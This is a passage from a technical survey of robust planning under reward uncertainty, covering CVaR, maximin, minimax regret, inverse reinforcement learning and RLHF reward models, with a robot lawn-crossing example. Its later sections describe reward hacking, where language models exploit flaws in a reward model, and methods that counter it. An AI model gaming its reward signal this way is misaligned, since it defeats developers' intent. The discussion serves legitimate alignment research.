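Suppose the posterior gives reward function rᵢ probability pᵢ, and an adversary may replace these probabilities with weights qᵢ that sum to 1, as long as no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/α. To make a policy look as bad as possible, the adversary gives the policy's worst reward function the largest weight allowed, then does the same for the next worst, and continues until the weights sum to 1. By then it has covered exactly the worst fraction α of the posterior, so

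CVaR_α(r·f) = min over q of Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ·f

The sum on the right is the policy's value under the reweighted mean reward Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ. Maximising CVaR is therefore a maximin problem over the set of mean rewards that the allowed reweightings can produce.

At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the weight on w = −3 from 0.1 to 0.5, so the mean penalty can lie anywhere in [−1.5, 0]. The shortcut's worst value over that interval is −5, which equals its CVaR. At α = 0.5, the interval is [−0.6, 0]. The two routes have equal value at −0.6, so the robot changes routes at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the interval shrinks to the posterior mean of −0.3, and at α = 0.1 or below, it is [−3, 0].

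The formula also implies that a policy's CVaR at α = 0.2 is a lower bound on its expected value under any posterior that gives no reward function more than five times its stated probability. Even a risk-neutral designer can therefore use CVaR, choosing α according to how badly the posterior might be miscalibrated. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) reports a similar match for uncertainty about how the process evolves. With a suitable set of distributions, the robust problem is the same as optimising a risk measure of the total cost.

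Reweighting works for regret too. The lowest achievable CVaR of regret equals the largest EVPI among the allowed reweightings. At α = 0.2 these include the least favourable prior, so the value is 4.8. At α = 0.8 the weight on w = −3 can rise only to 0.125, and the value is 3. The criteria then line up as follows:

| Priors the adversary may use | Worst expected value | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|
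| The posterior only | Expected value | Expected value |
| Reweightings by a factor of at most 1/α | CVaR of value | CVaR of regret |
| Every prior on the feasible set | Maximin | Minimax regret |

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret-based criteria when the prior is unrestricted, because an adversary that minimises value could set every reward to zero.

This table has no row for the percentile criterion because every worst case over priors is concave in f, and a percentile guarantee often isn't.

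### Credible sets and percentile guarantees

A credible set is a set S of rewards that holds at least 1 − ε of the posterior. As with sets of transition models, a policy's worst value over S is a valid guarantee at confidence 1 − ε. Conversely, if the policy's percentile guarantee is y, the rewards with r·f ≥ y themselves form a credible set, and the policy's worst value over it is at least y. So

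percentile guarantee of f = max over credible sets S of min over r in S of r·f

The percentile criterion is maximin in which the agent chooses the set of reward functions as well as the policy. Fixing a convex set in advance makes the problem much easier but usually lowers the guarantee.

The example of two lawns with independent owners shows how much the choice of set can matter. At 90% confidence, the designer might exclude only the case in which both owners mind. The remaining set holds 99% of the posterior, but it includes a case in which the first owner minds and another in which the second does, so the robot takes the road and guarantees 4. The designer could instead keep only the cases in which the first owner is relaxed. That set holds exactly 90% of the posterior, and crossing the first lawn guarantees 10.

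The loss can be very large when there are many unknowns. Suppose 50 rewards have independent Gaussian posteriors. An ellipsoid around the mean must extend 8.2 standard deviations to contain 95% of the posterior. This is because the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 67.5. Maximin over the ellipsoid therefore scores a policy at 8.2 standard deviations below its mean value, whereas the policy's own 95% guarantee is only 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The probability that the policy's value falls below its maximin score is about one in 10¹⁶, far smaller than the 5% the designer specified. The ellipsoid's radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of unknowns, from 3.3 standard deviations for five rewards to 23.5 for 500.

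An ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 would give every policy its exact guarantee, although it contains almost none of the posterior probability. Maximin over this smaller ellipsoid is the same cone program that solves the Gaussian percentile problem. A set can therefore give valid guarantees without being a credible set, but the designer needs to know the shape of the posterior to find one.

Another way to reduce the loss is to shape a credible set around a provisional policy f₀. In the Gaussian case, the designer could exclude the 4% of the posterior that is worst for f₀ and the 1% that lies outside a large ellipsoid. The remaining set holds at least 95% of the posterior. The guarantee for f₀ is then 1.75 standard deviations below its mean, and the guarantee for any other policy is at most 8.7 standard deviations below that policy's mean. Without the ellipsoid, the set would be unbounded,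 every other policy would have a worst value of minus infinity, and the search could never leave f₀.

Behzadian and colleagues similarly reshape their sets for uncertain transitions. In their version of the example with one transition and three outcomes, reshaping raised the 80% guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16. The direct calculation gave 0.15, so the reshaped set loses almost nothing, and its slightly higher value is probably due to sampling error.

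A Bayesian doesn't need a bound that covers every policy at once, because the posterior already takes the data into account. In the frequentist version, the true model is fixed and the guarantee holds for 95% of repeated datasets. A bound that covers every policy is useful here because the same data determine both the policy and its guarantee. This version needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues found its bounds much looser. On the pole-balancing problem, reshaping cut the loss to 0.12 with a posterior, but only from 0.78 to 0.77 without one.

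### Nested sets with probabilities

Some designers know more than a set and less than a posterior. Xu and Mannor's nested sets are for this case. Let O₁ ⊂ O₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Oₙ, where the true reward lies in Oᵢ with probability at least cᵢ, and cₙ = 1. The worst distribution for a policy puts probability c₁ on the worst reward in O₁, a further c₂ − c₁ on the worst reward in O₂, and so on. With c₀ = 0, the policy's score is

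Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) · min over r in Oᵢ of r·f

With one set, this criterion is maximin. With two sets, where the inner set contains only a nominal reward, it is Xu and Mannor's earlier weighted sum of nominal and worst-case value. With many sets, it can approach expected value. In the robot example, using the intervals [t, 0] with their exact posterior probabilities scores each policy by its posterior mean value, because lowering w never improves any policy's value.

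As in the CVaR case, only the mean matters. In the earlier example with the sets [−0.2, 0] and [−3, 0], the mean can be anywhere in [−0.48, 0]. The whole interval is above −0.6, so the robot takes the shortcut.

When only the rewards are uncertain, this reduction follows from the linearity of r·f, even if the rewards are coupled. It requires stronger assumptions when the transitions are uncertain. Julien Grand-Clément's introductory notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) prove a similar reduction for transition probabilities that are independent across states and redrawn at every step. If the probabilities are drawn only once, the problem is intractable in general, even when the agent knows the distribution and only two models are possible.

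Nested sets describe a distribution with a single peak better than one with several. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore also allow disjoint sets, which suit a population with distinct types of user. They add constraints on averages, but if the designer knows the mean reward exactly, the rest of the distribution has no effect and the agent maximises expected value. This kind of robustness protects against a wrong mean but not against a bad tail. To protect against both, *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) maximises a percentile guarantee that must hold for every reward distribution in a set.

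### Whether a prior can be defended

The best argument for set-based criteria is that there may be no evidence for the probabilities that determine the decision. Under expected value, the robot changes routes at p = 0.2, and a designer who has never met the user can hardly tell whether p is 0.15 or 0.25.

A Bayesian can reply that minimax regret also has an implicit prior, and that this prior is odd. If the road were worth 7 instead of 4, the least favourable probability of w = −3 would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the road's value is no evidence about how the user feels about grass. The reward set also needs a boundary. Chen and Bowling point out that worst-case analysis makes no sense for a posterior with unbounded support. Under a Gaussian posterior, every policy's worst value is minus infinity, so someone has to decide which rewards are too improbable to include.

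The set-based planner doesn't have to believe the least favourable prior, though, because that prior is a by-product of a bound that holds under every prior on the set. Some Bayesians have adopted such priors as a default. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) proposes them for an agent that is unsure which prior to choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that policies for worst-case priors were more robust than policies for uniform ones, though a policy designed for the worst case should be expected to do better on a test of robustness. The two kinds of prior can differ greatly. With a uniform prior over [−3, 0], the EVPI is only 0.6 and the robot takes the road.

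The prior is easy to defend when it comes from records. If 50 of the last 500 users minded the grass, 0.1 is a reasonable probability for the next one, and ignoring it would discard useful information. The case for a set-based criterion is much stronger when there is a single user and nobody has asked the question before.

### How each side uses more evidence

Evidence often makes a reward less likely without ruling it out. Suppose w is either 0 or −3. A user with w = −3 complains half the time after seeing tyre tracks, and a user with w = 0 never complains. After the user sees tracks three times without complaining, the posterior probability of w = −3 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.014. Both rewards are still feasible, so the minimax-regret robot still crosses with probability 0.2. Its designer could exclude w = −3 once the probability that a user with that reward would never have complained falls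 below 5%. It does so after the fifth occasion without a complaint, and the robot's crossing probability then jumps from 0.2 to 1.

Credible sets shrink slowly as data accumulate. In the example with 50 Gaussian rewards, the ellipsoid's margin is five times as wide as the policy's own margin. Since margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, the ellipsoid needs about 25 times as much data to give the same guarantee.

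Set-based criteria have an advantage when the evidence cannot distinguish between two rewards. If both rewards predict the same observations, more data will never move their relative odds from the prior odds. A posterior can therefore be narrow in most directions and still depend entirely on the prior in the one that determines the route. The feasible set keeps both rewards, so the planner can see that the evidence does not settle which is correct.

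Maximin can also fail to favour learning when the agent observes its rewards as it acts. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tries one at random and then keeps to the better action earns 9.5 on average. But a convex feasible set that contains both possibilities also contains the reward function that gives ½ for either action. Every policy earns 5 under that function, so no policy can guarantee more than 5, and an agent can guarantee 5 without learning by tossing a coin at every step. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, some policy that ignores the observed rewards is optimal under maximin. Minimax regret favours learning here, since the coin-tossing policy has a maximum regret of 5 and the learning policy only 0.5.

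### When the true reward is missing

Suppose the true penalty is w = −3, but the user misunderstands a question and confirms that w is at least −1. The feasible set shrinks to [−1, 0], and the minimax-regret robot crosses with probability 0.6. Its maximum regret over that set is 2.4, but its actual regret is 14.4. Maximin still chooses the road, only because the shortcut is worse than the road at w = −1. If the mistaken bound were −0.5, maximin would choose the shortcut, whose worst-case value over the feasible set would be 5, and the robot would earn −20.

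A Bayesian who allows for a 5% error rate handles a mistaken answer better. With w = −3 and w = 0 as the candidates, the mistaken answer lowers the probability of −3 from 0.1 to 0.006. One contrary answer brings it back to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.68. The first contrary answer leaves the set-based planner with no feasible reward, which at least shows that something is wrong. A posterior always sums to 1, so a Bayesian can detect the problem only by checking how improbable the answers were under every candidate.

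The error rate is also a guess, and errors may not be independent. If the user misreads the question in the same way three times, a posterior that treats the answers as independent puts the probability of w = −3 at about 0.00002. CVaR at α = 0.2 can raise that probability to at most 0.00008, so it barely protects the user. If the posterior leaves out w = −3, no value of α helps.

A designer who distrusts the posterior can use Xu and Mannor's weighted sum and give a fixed weight to the worst reward in a wide set, regardless of the evidence. That weight cannot be derived from the posterior, because it measures how much the designer distrusts the posterior.

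## Rewards inferred from demonstrations and comparisons

In the crossing example, the interval [−3, 0] and the odds of nine to one were given. In practice, an agent often has to work them out from what a person does or says. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and preference-based methods infer one from choices between pairs of outcomes.

Lazzati and Metelli write both demonstrations and comparisons as conditions on the reward. Let f_E be the occupancy frequencies of the demonstrator, usually called the expert, and let G₁ and G₂ be the total rewards along two recorded trajectories.

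| Evidence | Condition on r |
|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | r·f_E = V*(r) |
| The expert is suboptimal by at most t | r·f_E ≥ V*(r) − t |
| The expert maximises reward plus β times the entropy of its choices | The expert's policy is the best one for r under that objective |
| The user prefers trajectory 2 | G₁ ≤ G₂ |
| The user picks trajectory 1 with probability q | G₁ − G₂ = log(q/(1 − q)) |

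The last row is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability e^G₁/(e^G₁ + e^G₂), where G is a trajectory's return. The person usually picks the trajectory with the higher return.

If every reward also has a lower and an upper bound, all five feasible sets are polytopes. A stated preference gives one linear inequality, and a known choice probability gives one linear equation. For the optimal and suboptimal experts, V* is the largest value among finitely many deterministic policies, so the condition is a long list of inequalities, one per policy. A shorter version adds an unknown number V(s) for each state and requires

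V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) for every s and a, and Σₛ p₀(s)V(s) ≤ r·f_E + t.

The first condition makes V an upper bound on the optimal value, and the second then keeps the expert within t of it. For the entropy-seeking expert, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = β log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

where π_E is the expert's policy and V can be any function of the state. This is a set of linear equations with one free number per state. The linear programs for maximin and the methods for minimax regret therefore apply to all five kinds of evidence.

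Suppose the robot watches an expert take the road. If the expert is optimal, the road must be worth at least as much as the shortcut, so w is at most −0.6. If the expert might be suboptimal by up to 1 point, w is at most −0.5. If the expert is entropy-seeking and takes the road 88% of the time, the robot can solve for w exactly, but the answer depends on β. It is −0.8 with β = 1 and −1.6 with β = 5.

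Nobody observes the probability q in the last row directly. The data contain only a limited number of choices, and under the Bradley–Terry model no set of choices completely rules out a reward. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore keeps every reward model that explains the choices almost as well as the best one. The resulting set of reward values is convex but has curved sides, so it is not a polytope.

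### A posterior from a model of the demonstrator

A Bayesian needs to know how likely each candidate reward makes the observed behaviour. A common assumption is that the expert's choices are noisy, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. At the fork, the expert might take the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(6 + 10w)/τ)

where 6 + 10w is the shortcut's advantage over the road and the temperature τ measures how noisy the expert is. With τ = 6, an expert takes the road with probability 0.27 if w = 0 and 0.98 if w = −3. Seeing the expert take the road once raises the probability of w = −3 from 0.1 to 0.29. A robot that maximises expected value then switches to the road, because its threshold is 0.2. With τ = 60, the expert is close to tossing a coin, the probability rises only to 0.12, and the robot still takes the shortcut. A set-based planner that assumes an optimal expert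 would have ruled out w = 0 after the same observation.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every practical model of the expert is wrong to some degree. Most models assume that people are risk-neutral and discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Learning the model of the expert from the same data as the reward does not easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose impossibility results Skalse and Abate cite, showed that degenerate explanations then always fit the data. If the user takes the road out of habit, the robot with τ = 6 will mistake the habit for a preference and become more certain each day that the user hates tyre tracks.

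### When copying the expert is enough

If the expert is optimal and the agent knows the expert's whole policy, the agent doesn't need to choose a criterion. Every feasible reward satisfies r·f_E = V*(r), so copying the expert has zero regret under all of them and maximises the worst-case value, every percentile, CVaR and the mean. The choice of criterion can matter only if the data are limited, the expert is suboptimal or the agent faces different dynamics.

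With few demonstrations, the agent may reach states in which it has never seen the expert act. It cannot copy the expert there, but it may still be able to infer enough about the reward to plan. For example, a robot that has watched someone walk around one lawn can guess that it should avoid other lawns too.

If an expert is suboptimal by at most t, copying the expert has a maximum regret of at most t, and planning may not improve on that by much. In the example with t = 1, w lies in [−3, −0.5] and copying the expert has a maximum regret of 1. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.04, which reduces the maximum regret to 0.96.

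Changed dynamics make a bigger difference. Suppose an optimal expert takes the road, which shows that w is at most −0.6, and roadworks then reduce the road's value from 4 to −10. Copying the expert now has a maximum regret of 14, because the shortcut would be worth 4 if w = −0.6. The maximin policy still takes the road, because −10 is better than the shortcut's worst value of −20. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.58. A robot that maximises expected value takes the shortcut if the posterior mean of w is above −2.

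The entropy-seeking expert is a curious case. Substituting the formula for its feasible rewards into the value of a policy gives

r·f = β Σₛ,ₐ f(s,a) log π_E(a|s) + Σₛ p₀(s)V(s)

since the conditions on f cancel all the other terms in V. The unknown function V adds the same amount to every policy's value, so all the criteria choose the same policy. That policy need not be the expert's, because some of the expert's random choices cost it reward. The cancellation fails if the transition probabilities change, and then the feasible rewards can disagree about which policy is best.

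### Zero rewards and arbitrary scales

Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Under this restriction, maximin gives every policy the same value, so it cannot be used to distinguish the expert's policy from any other. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward is in the feasible set of any optimal expert. Every policy is worth 0 under that reward, and no policy can be worth less than 0 under a non-negative reward, so every policy has a maximin value of 0.

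Allowing negative rewards doesn't help. If rewards can lie between −1 and 1, a constant reward of −1 is also consistent with any optimal expert, and it gives every policy the lowest possible value. Maximin therefore can't rank policies until the designer makes a further assumption that excludes such rewards. Minimax regret doesn't require this assumption, because every policy has zero regret under a constant reward.

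Minimax regret depends on the scale of each reward function, but optimal demonstrations don't determine that scale, and neither do stated preferences without a noise model. If the size of the rewards isn't limited, any policy with positive regret under some feasible reward function has infinite maximum regret. The designer therefore has to normalise the rewards, and the choice of normalisation affects which policy minimises maximum regret.

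For example, suppose the shortcut takes 4 minutes and crosses 10 grass cells, while the road takes 10 minutes and crosses none. The evidence leaves open whether only time matters or a grass cell is as bad as a minute. If the weights are scaled so that the larger equals 1, taking the road has a regret of 6 in the first case, and taking the shortcut has a regret of 4 in the second. The minimax-regret policy then takes the shortcut with probability 0.6. If the weights must instead add up to 1, the second regret falls to 2 and the probability rises to 0.75. Scaling the weight vector to Euclidean length 1 gives a probability of 0.68. All three normalisations are standard, and the choice between them is not based on the user's preferences.

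The Bradley–Terry model turns choice probabilities into differences in reward, but only relative to the noise in the person's choices. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves all the probabilities the same, so a person who answers carelessly can look the same as one with weak preferences.

### Constants that no comparison can detect

Comparisons also leave the zero point of each reward undetermined. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 per step to the reward for w = −3. This raises the value of every policy under that reward by 30 without changing their ranking. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot reveal the bonus, because both trajectories earn the same amount of it. Demonstrations by an optimal expert cannot reveal it either.

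Under w = −3 the shortcut is now worth 10 instead of −20, and the road 34 instead of 4. The criteria respond as follows:

| Criterion | Shortcut before | Road before | Shortcut after | Road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | −20 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 95% guarantee | −20 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | −5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected value | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Maximum regret | 24 | 6 | 24 | 6 |

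Maximin, the 95% guarantee and CVaR all switch from the road to the shortcut, because the worst case for the road is now a user who doesn't mind the grass. Crossing the lawn saves that user only 4 points. Expected value rises by 3 for both routes, so maximizing it still gives the same choice. The regrets do not change, because V*(r) and r·f rise by the same amount.

This seems to me a serious problem for any criterion that compares values across rewards learned only from choices. The original example avoided it only because the designer fixed the road's value at 4 instead of inferring it from comparisons. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same invariance to added constants as a reason to base preference learning on regret.

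### Measuring value against a baseline

Another way to remove the constant is to score a policy by its advantage over a fixed baseline policy f_B:

r·f − r·f_B

Comparing each policy's return with a baseline's cancels any amount that a reward adds to every policy. Brown and colleagues used the demonstrator as the baseline when they applied CVaR to imitation learning. If only the rewards are uncertain, the worst-case version is as easy to solve as ordinary maximin, with f − f_B replacing f in the constraints that certify the guarantee. Copying the baseline guarantees an advantage of 0, so the policy with the best worst-case advantage never does worse than the baseline under any feasible reward.

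The baseline can decide the outcome, though. If the robot currently takes the road, switching to the shortcut gains 6 in one case and loses 24 in the other, so it stays on the road. If it currently takes the shortcut, switching to the road gains 24 in one case and loses 6 in the other, so it stays on the shortcut. The criterion only allows a change that causes no loss under any feasible reward. That suits a hospital that must justify any departure from its current treatment, but it works poorly for choosing between two new plans. If the baseline has the same value under every reward, the criterion is equivalent to maximin.

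The calculation becomes much harder when transition probabilities are uncertain. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline. They prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, as is even finding the worst transition model for one given policy. That single model has to be both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. Ordinary robust planning is tractable when uncertainty is independent at each state and action, but that independence doesn't guarantee tractability here.

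A standard shortcut is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case value is above the baseline's best-case value. With enough uncertainty, even the baseline fails this test when compared with itself. Petrik and colleagues show that the test can also reject a better policy. In their example, both policies pass through the same uncertain state, worth either 10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 extra point on the way there. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but it fails the test because its worst-case value is −9 and the baseline's best-case value is 10.

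Sometimes only a randomised policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline. In another of their examples, the baseline is worth 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One new action is worth 3 and 1 respectively, and another is worth 2 under both. Each action improves on the baseline under only one model, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains ½ on average under both.

The problem becomes tractable if the agent knows exactly what happens when it follows the baseline, because the baseline's value is then a constant and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues use this in an approximate algorithm that treats the baseline's transitions as known. They justify this by arguing that the data usually come from running the baseline.

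### Measuring how informative the evidence is

The same evidence can be sufficient for one application and useless for another. Lazzati and Metelli quantify this with a loss L(r,x) for each application, incurred by choosing x when r is the true reward. They choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set of rewards, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the application. If x is a policy and the loss is its regret, the uninformativeness is the minimax regret.

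Seeing an optimal expert take the road has an uninformativeness of 0 for choosing a route under the same conditions, but it helps little with estimating how much better the shortcut is than the road. This difference is 6 + 10w, which could be anything from −24 to 6 before the demonstration and from −24 to 0 after it. The best estimate after the demonstration is the midpoint, −12, and the uninformativeness is 12, compared with 15 before.

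Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves this estimation problem for any two policies. It accepts demonstrations from suboptimal experts and comparisons between trajectories or between policies. It first estimates occupancy frequencies and transition probabilities from samples. It then finds the largest and smallest values of r·f₁ − r·f₂ over the estimated feasible set by alternately adjusting the reward and increasing the penalties on conditions the reward violates. The midpoint of the two values is the estimate, and half their difference is the uninformativeness.

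Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the true uninformativeness by at most ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The number of samples and the running time grow polynomially with the problem size and 1/ε. The proof requires some reward that satisfies every condition by some margin. Assuming that an expert is exactly optimal leaves no margin, since no policy can achieve a return above V*(r), so the designer has to allow for some suboptimality even if the expert seems perfect.

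In their small experiment, a simulated person, Alice, drives for five steps along a three-lane road and assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle that lie on it. The task was to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer was 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, Rob-ReL computed bounds of −0.62 and 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. Because the bounds have opposite signs, the six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. The experiment also used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it tested the optimisation but not the estimation from samples.

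### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models learn rewards from comparisons on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If f(x,y) is the probability of prompt x times the probability of response y given x, the average score is again r·f.

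The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained against it tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Developers usually counter it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's responses have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty discourages all large changes, including good ones.

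In 2023, Coste and colleagues instead trained several reward models and combined their scores for each response. They tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An adversary may replace the posterior p over a response's reward with another distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The response's worst-case score is then

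−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The score approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change almost nothing, and it approaches the minimum as β goes to 0. If p is Gaussian, the score is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

For the shortcut under the two-point posterior, the formula gives 5.2 with β = 30 and −0.7 with β = 10, so the robot would switch to the road at some β between 10 and 30. The Gaussian version can be badly wrong. With β = 1 it gives −33.5, although the shortcut is never worth less than −20. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but they still recommend the Gaussian version for ensembles of a few models, which are too small to show the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

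Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty on the language model as the adversary's β, which would save the designer from tuning a second number. I see little justification for this beyond convenience, since the KL coefficient limits changes to the language model, while β measures distrust of the reward. They note that the two need not be equal. A designer who trusts the posterior should use the posterior mean reward, as in any expected-value problem, because the KL penalty does not depend on the reward.

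The minimum rule resembles maximin but differs from it in two ways. First, it takes the minimum over five sampled reward models rather than over all feasible rewards. If the models are sampled from the posterior, this minimum equals, in expectation, the 1-of-5 measure of Chen and Bowling, which still gives some weight to better outcomes. Second, the rule takes the minimum separately for each response, as if the rewards were rectangular. Suppose two reward models score response A at 1 and 0, response B at 0 and 1, and response C at 0.4 and 0.4. The minimum rule chooses C, while maximin over the two models chooses A or B with equal probability, which guarantees an expected score of 0.5 under either model.

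The undetermined constants also arise here. People compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt doesn't affect its predictions, and the constant can differ between models. Suppose one model scores A at 3 and B at 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If we add 5 to both of the second model's scores, the minimum rule uses the first model's scores and picks A. If we add 5 to the first model's scores instead, the rule picks B. Such constants can also change which response the variance rule picks, but not which has the highest mean.

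Ensembles also fail if their members make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which the minimum did worse than the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews similar evidence. Conservative rules helped most when the comparison labels were noisy. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training.

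### Lower quantiles and the chance of getting worse

A single reward model can also predict a distribution of rewards for each response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trained such a model and used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a score that penalises bad outcomes. Compared with training on the mean, this raised the 5th to 25th percentiles of the predicted reward and left the average about the same. The method approximates a percentile or tail criterion, again applied to each response separately. The same reward model provided both the training signal and these measurements, so the result doesn't show that people would find fewer responses unacceptable.

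*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) applies a percentile criterion to the whole policy. It assumes Gaussian uncertainty about the rewards and limits the probability that the new policy is worse than the initial one. Comparing the two policies cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all the responses to a prompt. In an example with three options, ignoring the uncertainty gave a 39% chance of doing worse than an initial policy that chose at random. Using the variances reduced this to 0.15%. Leaving the policy unchanged would reduce it to zero, so such figures need to be read alongside the average improvement.

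Some work on language models applies CVaR to the randomness of sampled responses rather than to uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version of RLHF that improves the average over the worst fraction α of sampled responses. This protects users against an unlucky response but not against errors in the reward model.

### Pessimistic optimisation

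Recent methods build the worst case into training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model itself so that developers can optimise against it freely. Their method, PET, approximately solves

min over r of max over f of [ r·f − r·f_ref + η·loss(r) ]

where f_ref is the reference model's policy and loss(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons. The inner maximum looks for a policy that r rates far above the reference, and the outer minimum lowers that rating as far as the comparisons allow. PET therefore approximates maximin against a baseline, with a soft penalty in place of a strict feasible set. Xu and colleagues subtract the reference policy's score because the comparisons reveal only differences.

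In practice, the inner step samples up to 128 responses and picks the one with the highest score. The outer step then adjusts the reward model to lower the scores of these winners relative to the reference, while still fitting the comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested this on summarising text with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The highest-scoring of 64 summaries won 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one.

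They then trained the language model against each reward model, with and without the KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Training without the KL penalty failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. However, the best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above the best result without it, so on this task PET could replace the KL penalty but hardly improved on it. The gain was clearer on a second task, in which the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the true reward was known. Xu and colleagues report a score of 98.3 for PET on that task, 91.8 for standard training with the KL penalty, and between 92.8 and 95.0 for three other methods.

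*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* uses the same criterion with an explicit feasible set, which contains all the reward models that explain the comparisons well enough. In each round, it maximises the worst-case advantage over the previous round's policy across this set. Because the baseline is updated each round, later rounds can move away from an early cautious choice.

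*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one DPO model on each, and gives each response the lowest of its implied rewards. This approximates maximin over the ensemble for each response separately.

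PEPO removes the constants before it takes the minimum. For each prompt, it computes a model's average implied reward over responses held out from that model's training, then subtracts this average from the model's implied rewards. This centres all the models at the same point and in effect uses the average response in the data as the baseline.

PEPO can generate text by drawing a response from one of its models and accepting it with a probability that is lower if another model is much less likely to produce it. The more the models' probabilities differ for a prompt, the longer this takes. A faster version, which Barla and colleagues used for most of their experiments, applies the minimum to one word fragment at a time.

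The theorem for PEPO compares it with any other policy whose responses the data cover well. The error shrinks as √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C is larger when coverage is worse. If the other policy always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data for each prompt, C is 10. For plain DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy, which may favour responses that rarely appear in the data. However, the theorem treats every prompt and response as a separate case, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for real language models, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

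In those experiments, plain DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO beat the initial model 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic variants of DPO scored 70.7% and 82.8%. Barla and colleagues report each method at its best point in training, which hides some of the harm over-optimisation does to the weaker methods. More caution did not always help. With the 7-billion-parameter models, using more than two ensemble members made the results worse because each member had less data.

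*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking when the model later continues to learn online. Conservatism here means staying close to a reference model, as with the KL penalty, so the finding does not directly concern planning for the worst feasible reward. It does undermine the common assumption that a model that starts closer to its reference will be safer once it begins to optimise an imperfect reward.

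## Choosing questions about the reward

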